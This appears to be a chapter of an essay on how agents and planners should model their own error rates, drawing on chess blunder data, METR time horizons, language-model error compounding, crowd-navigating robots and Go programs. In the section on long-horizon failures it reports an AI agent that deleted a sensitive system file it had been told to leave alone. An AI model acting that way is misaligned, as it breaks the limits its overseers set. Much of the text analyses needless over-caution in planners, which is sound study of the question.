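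A small game shows what the ranking adds. One player hides a penny heads up or tails up. The other can either guess which side is up and win the penny if right, or just grab it. Grabbing always works, so the second player should grab, and Selten's test allows any way of hiding the penny. But under Myerson's condition, if the first player usually hid it heads up, guessing heads would be the less costly mistake and so by far the more common one, and the first player would do better to hide it tails up. Only an even chance of each meets Myerson's condition. Eric van Damme proved in 1984 that the condition, applied to whole plans, always leads to a quasi-perfect equilibrium, so Ann would keep the task.

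Softmax and Myerson's rule both assume that an agent makes a mistake less often the more harmful it would be. This is plausible when the agent can see the harm and take more care. It is much less plausible when someone's finger slips and they hit the wrong button, or when a chess player leaves her queen undefended because she hasn't noticed the threat.

### Where chess players go wrong

Regan's data allow a rough check, because a chess program can score every move. He measured the average loss per move in several thousand games by players rated near 2200, well above ordinary club strength. They lost about a tenth of a pawn per move in level positions, two tenths when they were 1.1 pawns ahead, and three tenths when they were 1.1 pawns behind. The average loss rose linearly with the size of the lead or deficit, and Regan found much the same pattern for amateurs rated near 1400 and grandmasters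 near 2600.

Regan concludes that people judge differences in value relative to the total at stake, just as shoppers will cross town to save $10 on a $20 radio but not on a $1,000 television. In softmax terms, λ falls as the position becomes more unbalanced. He also considers another possible explanation, that the program's values for different moves are further apart in such positions. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that computers' errors also grow with either side's advantage, but much less sharply, so the program's scale can't easily explain the whole effect.

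For a player considering a sacrifice, her record in quiet, level positions is the wrong one to use. If the sacrifice works, she will be well ahead on the program's scale, and players who are 1.1 pawns ahead lose twice as much per move as players in level positions.

The same paper reports that, at almost any level of advantage or disadvantage, human players score 2–3% less when it is their own turn to move than when it is the opponent's. This gap measures the standard planner's optimism, because the program's evaluation assumes that the next move will be the best one, and the player may not find it.

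*A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (Regan, 2016) examined large errors in 1.15 million positions from 18,702 games between evenly matched players, counting a move as a blunder if it lost at least a pawn and a half. Players who were ahead by a tiny fraction of a pawn blundered less than half as often as players who were behind by a tiny fraction. Among players rated 2600 or more, the blunder rate was six times higher for those slightly behind. No sensible theory of how much an error matters predicts such a jump between two nearly identical positions, and nerves are an unlikely cause, since the strongest players show it most.

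Regan suspects that part of the effect comes from the program that measures the errors. Programs give a value of exactly zero to positions where both sides must repeat moves, and many complicated positions end up there. If a player who is slightly ahead makes a bad move, the value may drop only to zero, so the program records a small error. For a player already at zero or below, nothing limits the recorded loss in this way. Regan predicts that the effect will be absent in games that rule out repetition, such as Go. If he is right, an error model fitted to such data would lead a player to expect larger errors in positions that are no harder for her than neighbouring ones.

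### Success on longer tasks

Chess programs can evaluate each move, but for most work done by AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), the only record is whether the whole task succeeded. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, summarizes such records by a time horizon, the length of task that a system succeeds at 50% of the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person.

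Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model for METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, whatever it has already done. If T is its time horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is the ten-step example with minutes in place of choices. An agent that gets through all ten steps half the time has an error rate of about 6.7% per step, and could manage only about three steps with 80% reliability. Under Ord's model, the horizon for 80% success is always 0.32 times the horizon for 50%, and for 99% success it is about a seventieth. An agent with a time horizon of one hour should prefer a sure 0.8 to any all-or-nothing task longer than about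 19 minutes.

A model with a constant rate of failure fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. However, it predicts that a system's horizon at 50% success will be about three times its horizon at 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system at the time, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a gap of about four times. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gives a gap of four to six times across AI models.

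In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale and k the shape. The rate of failure is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is lower, and rises if it is higher. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The difference is large away from the 50% mark. On a task a tenth as long as its time horizon, an agent with k = 0.6 fails 16% of the time and one with a constant rate only 7%. On a task ten times as long, the first succeeds about 6% of the time and the second once in a thousand tries.

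A falling failure rate across many tasks doesn't show that an agent is less likely to fail once it has survived the first half of a given task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half a 10% risk. At the first step, 5.5% of attempts fail. By the eleventh step, most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed, and only 3.5% of the remaining attempts fail there. The failure rate has fallen even though no task became safer. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the kinds of curve Ord and METR fitted can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

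Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of a two-hour task of equal difficulty, so the curve for "both runs succeed" should match the ordinary curve at double the length. If the failure rate rises within a task, doubling the length lowers the chance of success more than adding a second run does, and the curve matches at less than double the length.

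Zhao applied this to two sets of METR data, with about 41,600 and 24,000 runs. No model in either set showed clear evidence of a failure rate that falls within tasks. In the earlier set, all five of the strongest models showed signs of a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches, which are less likely to share a fault. In the later set, three of the five strong models that allowed the same comparison showed a rising rate, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated. A rising rate may also appear because long tasks are harder for an AI than the human time suggests. For planning, the safest conclusion is that getting through the first five steps is no reason to expect fewer mistakes in the next five.

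### Errors that lead to more errors

Most calculations with the ten-step example assume that slips are independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested that assumption on language models, using a task so easy that errors could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

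If a model's accuracy is a constant p at each step, its chance of a perfect record drops below half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Nearly all the models Sinha and colleagues tested were close to perfect on the first step, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below half within 15 turns because its accuracy at each turn was dropping. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the drop was not just due to earlier mistakes being carried forward.

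The remaining explanations were that the length of the conversation reduced the models' accuracy, or that their own mistakes led to more mistakes. To separate these, the researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers contained wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history had no errors, and fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers, so both explanations were partly right. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost unaffected by length but still did worse after a history full of errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

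Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the old answers from the record helped the other models, but asking them to check their work did not fully remove the effect. The reasoning models could also take far more steps in one go. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. If the errors were independent, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

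Adding numbers is a narrow test, but *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports related results on harder problems. It compares how well models do on each problem with and without an earlier mistake in the conversation, over 50 attempts per problem. A high correlation between the two means that a model does well on largely the same problems in both cases. The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, which is too low to distinguish from zero. For the small model Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 0.30 after two mistakes to about zero after ten. For some models, then, the error rate on runs without an earlier mistake is a poor guide to which problems they will get wrong after one.

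A change in the error rate after the first slip doesn't matter in the original ten-step example, because that slip is fatal. The planner needs only the error rate of an agent that has made no mistakes yet. The change matters a great deal when the agent can recover. With one slip allowed and an error rate of 5%, going on was worth 0.914. If the first slip raises the error rate to 20% for the remaining choices, going on is worth only 0.763, and the agent should take the sure 0.8. A planner that had measured only the 5% would have chosen to go on, even though the agent was likely to slip again after a first mistake.

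Human errors can also be correlated. Regan reports that a chess player's choices on consecutive turns are not independent, because a plan formed on one turn shapes the next. In the 2014 world championship match, Viswanathan Anand was busy advancing a pawn and missed the chance to punish a blunder by Magnus Carlsen. Regan corrects for this dependence by treating a game as if it had fewer moves, which makes his estimates less certain but does not change the error rate.

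Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, looked for the point where agents break down in more realistic work. They built over 700 tasks in four areas (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots), lengthened them by adding subtasks, and collected more than 3,100 runs by models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families. In all four areas, success held up or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks for websites and simulated robots, and later for operating systems and databases. A planner therefore can't apply an error rate from one kind of work to another, or extend it from short tasks to long ones by simple multiplication.

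A language model, acting as judge, also classified the failures. About 72.5% arose while the agent was carrying out the task, through causes such as misreading the instructions, bad planning and building on earlier mistakes. The other 27.5% came from limits of memory and from false assumptions. In one case, an agent that had been told to leave sensitive system files alone later ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its record. The judge agreed well with a human expert, but on only 40 runs, and two human experts agreed with each other less well, so the percentages are best taken as rough. It is clearer that several of these failures become more likely as the task gets longer, an effect that a fixed error rate per step does not capture.

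### Forecasting errors before acting

An agent can use a record of its mistakes to change its plan as well as to decide whether to attempt the task. Most language-model agents that review their own work do so after something has gone wrong. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent review its plan before starting on it.

The first part builds a short list of typical errors. The researchers ran an agent three times on each practice question and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. A language model compared the good and bad attempts and grouped the causes of the errors. After some editing by hand, three kinds of error remained: failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources too superficially.

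In the second part, the agent checks each plan against the list and revises it before acting, including any new plan it makes partway through. In one task, the agent had spent 14 steps looking for a website that no longer existed. It then planned to fetch an image from an archived copy. When it checked this plan, it found that its tool could not retrieve images, so it read the archived page's text instead and found the answer.

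The main test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. The agents used GPT-4.1.

| Agent | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No review | 46.1% |
| Review after acting (either of two standard methods) | 49.7% |
| Full method | 58.2% |
| Without the list of past errors | 50.3% |
| Without new plans partway through | 51.5% |

Reviewing plans in advance without the list gained only about four points, so a general instruction to look for trouble ahead helps little. The agent needed to know what kinds of trouble it usually got into. The method cost about 18% more to run. The full gain was 20 more correct answers out of 165 questions, and the smaller differences in the table amount to fewer than ten answers.

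These results show that a language model can use a forecast of its errors, but they don't show that it can tell how likely it is to succeed. The check found a serious flaw in 74% of the plans it examined. Such frequent warnings can lead an agent to improve many of its plans, but they give a planner little help in choosing between an attempt and a sure 0.8. To inform that choice, the agent would have to state a probability of success before each attempt, and someone would have to compare those probabilities with the results, as Regan does with chess moves. The evidence from *Pigeonholing* suggests that such forecasts would also need updating after every mistake.

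### Error rates that go out of date

Even a well-tested error model describes an agent as it was when the data were collected. This can be a serious problem for AI agents, because developers keep replacing the underlying model. Kwa, West and colleagues found in 2025 that time horizons were doubling about every 207 days. By November 2026, METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

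Suppose an agent has an error rate of 5% in the ten-step example, so that going on is worth 0.599. If its successors improve at METR's pace, and the constant-rate model holds, the value of going on will rise to 0.774 after 3.6 months, pass 0.8 after a little more than four months, and reach 0.880 after 7.2 months. A planner that still relied on last year's record would decide against going on even though it had become clearly the better option.

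Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which averages like METR's don't show. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. But their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for running finished models. A planner that used 46% for all three would be too cautious about monitoring and too confident about the other two.

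### What an agent can't learn from the safe option

The obvious way to keep an error model up to date is to go on collecting data, but the agent's own choices can prevent this. Suppose a planner in the ten-step example is unsure of its error rate, and expresses its belief as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Beta(1, 19) is the belief of a planner that has, in effect, seen one slip and 19 correct choices. It gives an average error rate of 1/20, or 5%. Each further correct choice adds 1 to the second number and each slip adds 1 to the first. The chance of ten correct choices in a row is therefore

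19/20 × 20/21 × 21/22 × … × 28/29 = 19/29 = 0.655

This is higher than the 0.599 for a known rate of 5%, because each success along the way is evidence that the true rate is lower. It is still less than 0.8, so the planner takes the sure payoff. Taking it provides no new evidence about the error rate, so the planner's belief stays at Beta(1, 19) and it makes the same choice every time, even if its true error rate is zero. Self-AIXI's false belief that it would return to "up" lasted for a similar reason.

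Overconfidence is easier to correct, because an agent that wrongly thinks it can complete the ten steps will try, fail, and be able to learn from the failure. In a group of agents with mistaken error models, the overconfident agents' errors will therefore tend to disappear over time, while the timid agents' errors remain.

Practice can end the deadlock if slips in practice have no penalty. After three runs of ten choices without a mistake, the planner's belief about its error rate is Beta(1, 49). Going on is then worth 49/59 = 0.83, which is more than 0.8, so the planner changes its choice. Two clean runs would not quite be enough, since going on would be worth 39/49 = 0.796. Before practising, the planner puts the chance of three clean runs at 19/49, or about 39%. If it makes one slip in the thirty choices, going on is worth 0.687 and it stays with the 0.8.

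For a single decision, the practice has a 39% chance of raising the expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.83, an average gain of only about 0.012. The gain grows if the choice will come up many times. If practice is impossible, the agent can learn only by going on for real. It might go on every time until its first failure and take the 0.8 from then on. The first attempt yields 0.145 less on average than taking the 0.8. Under the agent's own belief, this plan beats always taking the 0.8 only if it will face the choice at least 13 times.

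Practice also has to resemble the real task. A chess player solving puzzles at home knows that each has a winning move, but during a game she doesn't know whether there is one. Similarly, a language model that practises with no mistakes in its record may do worse once its record contains one.

The planner can give less weight to old evidence that comes from an earlier version of the agent. Counting each old observation as half an observation turns Beta(1, 19) into Beta(0.5, 9.5). The average error rate is still 5%, and going on is worth 0.693, so the planner still begins with the sure payoff. But new evidence now has more influence, and a single clean practice run raises the value of going on to 0.811, which is enough for the planner to go on instead.

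## When self-doubt leads to poor defensive choices

An out-of-date error model does harm only when it changes what the agent does. Let V be the true value of continuing, V̂ the planner's estimate of it, and s the value of the safe option. The planner takes the safe option when V̂ < s. If the error model understates the value of continuing so much that V̂ < s < V, this choice is a poor one and the loss is V − s. Overstating the value can cause the opposite mistake, in which the planner continues even though V < s and loses s − V.

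### The loss from a wrong error rate

In the ten-step example, an agent with a true error rate of 1% that assumes 5% gives up 0.904 − 0.8 = 0.104 by taking the sure payoff. If the two rates are reversed, it turns down the sure payoff and loses 0.8 − 0.599 = 0.201.

| True error rate | True value of going on | Loss from taking 0.8 | Loss from going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.904 | 0.104 | none |
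| 2% | 0.817 | 0.017 | none |
| 3% | 0.737 | none | 0.063 |
| 5% | 0.599 | none | 0.201 |

Assuming the wrong rate causes a loss only when the assumed rate and the true rate fall on opposite sides of the switching point, 2.2%. The size of the gap between them does not matter in itself. An agent with a true rate of 1% loses the same 0.104 whether it assumes 3% or 30%, and an agent with a true rate of 3% loses nothing by assuming 30%.

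An agent that holds back and takes the 0.8 when its true rate is 1% may still have reasoned well. Suppose it knows only that its rate is either 1% or 5%. Wrongly going on would lose it about twice as much as wrongly holding back, so it should go on only if it is at least 66% sure that the rate is 1%. Its self-doubt has led to a poor choice if it holds back when it already has enough evidence to be that sure, or could easily get it. Holding back won't provide that evidence, as the up-and-down example showed.

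### Mistakes the agent would never make

A planner can estimate its error rate correctly and still be too cautious, because it expects worse mistakes than it would actually make. Suppose a chess player can steer the game into a sharp position or a quiet one. In the sharp position she has 30 legal moves. One is worth 1, one is worth 0.9, and the other 28 give away her queen and are worth 0. The quiet position is worth 0.92 whatever she plays. She misses the best move 10% of the time.

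In this example, a chess player has a 10% chance of missing the best move in a sharp position. The best move is worth 1, the second best is worth 0.9, and the other 28 lose her queen and are worth 0. If the planner spreads her mistakes evenly over the 29 wrong moves, it values the sharp position at 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.9 / 29) = 0.903, so it recommends a quiet position worth 0.92. But a player who is thinking at all won't give away her queen for nothing. When she misses the best move she plays the second best, so the sharp position is really worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and following the advice lowers her expected score by 0.07. With only three queen-losing moves on the board, the even spread would give 0.9225 and the planner would recommend the sharp position, although the extra 25 moves have no effect on how she plays.

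An error model that makes worse mistakes less likely, such as the softmax rule, largely avoids this. But spreading errors evenly can also make the planner too optimistic. Suppose that 28 of the wrong moves are worth 0.95 and the last one loses but looks strongest at first sight. The planner gives the losing move a probability of about 0.3% and values the position at 0.992. If the player chooses the losing move every time she misses the best one, the position is worth 0.9, and she should have chosen the quiet position. The planner needs to know which bad moves tempt her, and it can't work that out from how many there are or how bad each one is.

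Programmers of computer Go met a related problem when they tried to make simulated play more realistic. *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing* discusses the paradox that a stronger simulation policy can weaken the search that relies on it. *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice* compares two ways of setting the policy's preferences. One learns from examples of good moves, and the other adjusts the preferences until simulated games tend to end with the right result. The two methods produced very different preferences, and the second sometimes favoured moves that the first rated terrible. A self-model should therefore be judged by the values it produces, even if some of its moves look odd.

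### Mistakes the agent can undo

The original ten-step example treats every slip as fatal, but few real tasks are like that. Suppose an agent slips on 5% of its choices but can undo 90% of those slips. Only 0.5% of its choices then end the attempt, so continuing is worth 0.995¹⁰ = 0.951. A planner that treats every slip as fatal values continuing at only 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, so it takes the alternative worth 0.8 and loses 0.151 in expected value.

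At this error rate, continuing is the better option if the agent can undo at least 56% of its errors. Being able to undo half of its errors improves the agent's prospects exactly as much as making half as many.

Repairs may reduce the payoff, but the agent can expect to make only about 0.44 repairable slips per attempt, so going on still beats the sure payoff if each repair subtracts up to 0.34, about a third of the prize. The agent also has to notice a slip before it can undo it. If it overlooks one in ten repairable slips, and these prove fatal, going on is worth 0.909. A more serious worry is that one error can make others more likely, as happened with the language models that had to keep a running total. A planner should therefore measure how well the agent recovers from real slips before it includes recovery in its estimates.

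### Safeguards that add up

Two precautions that are harmless separately can lead to a poor decision when a planner uses both. For example, an agent might have a true error rate of 1% and use the robustness factor R, which raises the utility of moderate results. With R = 0.6, the sure payoff of 0.8 has a utility of 0.8^0.4 = 0.915.

| Safeguards | Going on | Safe option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
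| None | 1 | 0.8 | go on |
| Error rate of 1% | 0.904 | 0.8 | go on |
| R = 0.6 | 1 | 0.915 | go on |
| Both | 0.904 | 0.915 | take 0.8 |

Whether the last choice is a mistake depends on why the planner uses R. If the agent's owner really dislikes uncertain results, the agent is right, by the owner's standard, to give up 0.104 of average payoff for certainty. If somebody set R to 0.6 because the agent sometimes slips, the choice is a mistake, because the planner has counted the slips twice.

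Small margins hidden in the estimates are harder to spot. Suppose the task really has ten steps, an error rate of 1% and a prize of 1. One engineer rounds the error rate up to 1.5%, another allows for twelve steps, and a third marks the prize down to 0.95. Going on is still worth at least 0.859 after any one of these changes, and at least 0.817 after any two. After all three it is worth 0.792, so the planner takes the 0.8. Each change is reasonable, and no engineer would see the problem by checking only their own figure. It is safer to use best estimates throughout and apply one explicit margin at the end.

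### Robots that freeze in crowds

The best-known case of excessive caution in planning comes from robotics. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a robot that has to cross a busy room. Once the crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive movements, although there is usually a way through. Researchers have disagreed about the cause of this freezing-robot problem.

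One explanation for poor defensive choices is that the planner leaves out measurements the robot will make later, as the usual planners did when Du Toit and Burdick examined them in *Robotic Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, Uncertain Environments*. The further ahead such a planner looks, the less certain its estimates of where people will be. Suppose a robot has to pass between two people who are 2 metres apart, and must leave a margin of 2.33 standard deviations on each side to keep the risk at 1%. If its estimate of each person's position has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the margins take up 0.93 metres and leave about a metre for the robot. If the planner expects the standard deviation to grow to 1 metre by the time the robot reaches the gap, the margins alone need about 4.65 metres, so it rejects the gap.

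But the robot will see both people as it approaches. Du Toit and Burdick's new planner therefore assumes that the robot will receive the most likely measurement at each later step. This assumption reduces the predicted uncertainty without changing the predicted positions. When two simulated people walked towards the robot, the older planner went round both, while the new one planned a path between them. In 200 simulated trials with two people crossing the robot's path, the new planner's path was shorter than the older planner's in 72% of trials and at least 20% shorter in 17.5% of trials.

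The older planner is pessimistic because it assumes its later self will carry out a fixed list of movements without observing anything new, and slips play no part in this. A planner undervalues the two boxes in much the same way if it doesn't account for being able to read the label later. Replanning limits the damage. In a test with a single fixed obstacle, the older planner's plan swung wide and never reached the goal, but the robot's actual path was close to the new planner's because both planners replanned after every step. The pessimism does harm when the robot has to commit early to one side or the other.

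Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that better prediction would not keep a robot from freezing. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone would walk, it would treat those paths as fixed, and a dense enough crowd would leave it no free path. People get through such crowds by making room for one another, which the planner does not model. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) mentions both poor prediction and unmodeled cooperation as explanations for freezing, and accepts Trautman's conclusion that a model of joint avoidance is necessary.

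Trautman's remedy begins with a separate forecast of each person's path and of the robot's. For every pair and every moment, it multiplies the probability of the combined paths by

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how far apart they try to stay, and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly they do so. Combinations in which two of them nearly collide become very improbable, so the forecast paths bend around each other. The robot then follows its own path in the most probable combination. It doesn't assume that people must give way. If someone keeps walking straight at it, the new observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes round.

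He tested the method in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, where a robot had to travel 6 metres through the crowd. He compared four planners with people driving the robot by remote control, across 488 runs. The next table covers the three planners that forecast people's whole paths.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Expects cooperation, simpler forecasts | 89 | 28% |
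| Expects cooperation, allows for several destinations | 108 | 19% |

The fourth planner planned only half a second ahead and slowed down whenever a collision seemed likely. In crowds denser than about 0.55 people per square metre, it hardly moved and was in effect waiting for the lunchtime crowd to thin.

When the planner that ignored cooperation found no safe path through the middle, it often crept along the wall, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting things. To avoid people who would have stepped aside, it chose a route that left no room for its own errors. Trautman himself walked behind the robot and decided when a collision was imminent, so his expectations may have affected the counts, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 63% to 19%. Accounting for cooperation was not enough above 0.8 people per square metre, where all of these planners failed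 regularly.

Later planners try to prevent freezing in different ways. *Frozone* (2020) defines freezing by the gaps between neighbouring pedestrians. If every gap ahead is narrower than the distance the robot must keep, the planner rejects all forward movement. The method predicts where such a barrier will form and steers the robot round that area. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the robot join a group already walking roughly its way. A learned policy picks a point to follow, and a second program plans safe movements towards it over the next few moments. The robot froze less than with earlier methods in their tests, and they then ran it in a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka without retraining. Some of the tests used recordings of pedestrians, who could not react to the robot, so following a stream of people may give a robot some of the benefit of cooperation even when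 nobody makes room for it.

A robot that learns by trial and error can freeze in a dense crowd if it is penalised for each person it comes close to, because the penalties can add up to more than the reward for making progress. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) scale the penalties down as more people surround the robot. They trained it in simulation with 11 to 16 pedestrians in a space 3 metres square and tested it with up to 21. It reached its goal in over 99% of episodes and did so without a collision in 86%. A standard geometric method, which looks for a velocity that avoids everyone, stayed safe but froze much more often. The comparison shows that removing excess caution can lead to more collisions. Hitting someone on roughly one trip in seven may be acceptable for a light, slow robot, but not for a forklift.

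### Slack moves in Go

Go programs once had a reputation for odd play in one-sided games. In Go, two players place stones to surround territory, and the one with more points at the end wins. For years the strongest programs used Monte Carlo tree search and recorded each simulated game only as a win or a loss. When far ahead, they gave away points with slack moves, and when far behind, they tried desperate moves that a competent opponent could easily answer.

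Part of the cause was statistical. If two moves would win 99.0% and 99.2% of simulated games, telling them apart with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) takes about 18,000 simulations of each. If the game were close and the moves won 50% and 55%, it would take about 800 of each. So in a lopsided game, the program was choosing almost at random among moves that looked equally good or equally hopeless.

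Dynamic komi makes the game look close again by adjusting the program's score at the end of each simulated game. If the program is ahead, it subtracts points, so that only a comfortable win counts as a win. If it is behind, it adds points. Baudiš's master's thesis, *MCTS se sdílením informací*, describes dynamic komi as one of several improvements to his program Pachi. He measured a positive effect on Pachi's results against other programs.

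Maximizing the expected score would be simpler, but it makes programs take foolish gambles. Suppose one move wins by 30 points 60% of the time and otherwise loses by 1 point, while another wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. The average margins are 17.6 and 0.45 points, so a program that maximizes its expected score picks the first move, even though that move loses 40% of the time.

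KataGo, the program that Wu (2019) describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, mainly tries to win but gives some weight to the score. During training, it also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. A version trained without those predictions was 190 Elo points weaker after the same amount of computing, a gap at which the stronger side wins about three games in four. That version needed about 1.65 times as much training to match the full program's strength. These figures measure how fast the program learned, not whether it played fewer slack moves.

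If winning is the only aim, the margin doesn't matter, so a program can be right to play a slack move that gives up ten points to remove a small risk. But whether it is right depends on the program's forecast of its own later play. Suppose it leads by 10 points. It can keep the lead at a 1% risk of losing the game immediately, or play a slack move that removes the risk and cuts the lead to 3. If it will make no further mistakes, the slack move is better because it wins for certain. If there is a 10% chance that it will later throw away 5 points, the slack move wins only 90% of the time, while keeping the lead wins 99%, because a 10-point lead survives the mistake. A program that plays the slack move in this second case has too little self-doubt, even though the move looks defensive.

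Desperate moves come from wrongly predicting how the opponent will play. In a handicap game, the stronger player starts well behind and relies on the opponent to make mistakes. A program that simulates an opponent as strong as itself evaluates nearly every continuation as lost, so it cannot tell patient play from a hopeless trick. Wu notes that in many strategy games, strong players look for simple options when they are winning and complications when they are losing. Both habits make sense if every player makes mistakes, because the leader has more chances to make one in a complicated position.

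### When the defensive choice is right

An agent should be more cautious when a failure would also end its later opportunities. Suppose an agent with a 1% error rate per step faces the ten-step choice repeatedly, and each round is worth 0.9 times as much as the one before. If a failure loses only that round's prize, the agent should go on, because going on every time is worth a total of 9.04 and taking the sure 0.8 every time is worth 8. If a failure ends the series, going on every time is worth only 4.86. The agent should then take the sure payoff unless its error rate is below about 0.25%, roughly a ninth of the rate it could tolerate in a single round.

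Self-doubt doesn't justify assuming the worst everywhere. *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, by Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, reserves worst-case planning for critical states, where an action can do irreparable damage. The paper's example is a vehicle that cannot reverse and is about to enter a narrow hallway that may be a dead end. In a crowd, the critical moment is the last one before a possible collision. Until then, the robot plans as if people will behave normally.

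In 20 simulated crossings with several pedestrians, some considerate and some not, a planner that assumed the worst throughout delayed the robot by 4.95 seconds on average, and the selective planner delayed it by 3.22 seconds, or 35% less. Neither hit anyone. A planner that trusted people to cooperate and had no safety check would have had a collision in 70% of the trials. Adding an emergency check to the trusting planner also prevented collisions, with a delay of 3.35 seconds, which is too close to 3.22 to tell the two apart with so few trials. But the trusting planner predicted the need to slow down in only 30% of cases, compared with 85% for the selective one, so the robot usually had to brake unexpectedly. Twenty trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%, although the selective planner also hit nobody in simpler tests with one pedestrian.

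A defensive choice is also sound if the agent has measured its error rate well and the whole plausible range lies on the same side of the switching point. For example, an agent that has failed 40 times in 1,000 tries is right to take the 0.8. A defensive choice may also be sound because the safe option gives up very little. If the sure payoff were 0.95, taking it would give up at most 0.05, and going on would be better only at an error rate below about 0.5%. Few agents can be confident that their error rate is that low, and finding out might take more effort than the 0.05 is worth.

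Before it settles for a defensive choice, a planner can run these checks:

1. Find the error rate at which the choice would switch, and compare it with the range that the agent's record supports.
2. List the mistakes behind the low value of going on, and ask whether the agent has ever made them or would be tempted to.
3. Separate the slips that end the attempt from those the agent can notice and repair.
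4. Allow for what the agent will see later and for its chance to change course.
5. Take out the safeguards one at a time, and look for any risk that two of them cover.
6. Apply the same error model to the safe option, which may need more precision than it seems to.
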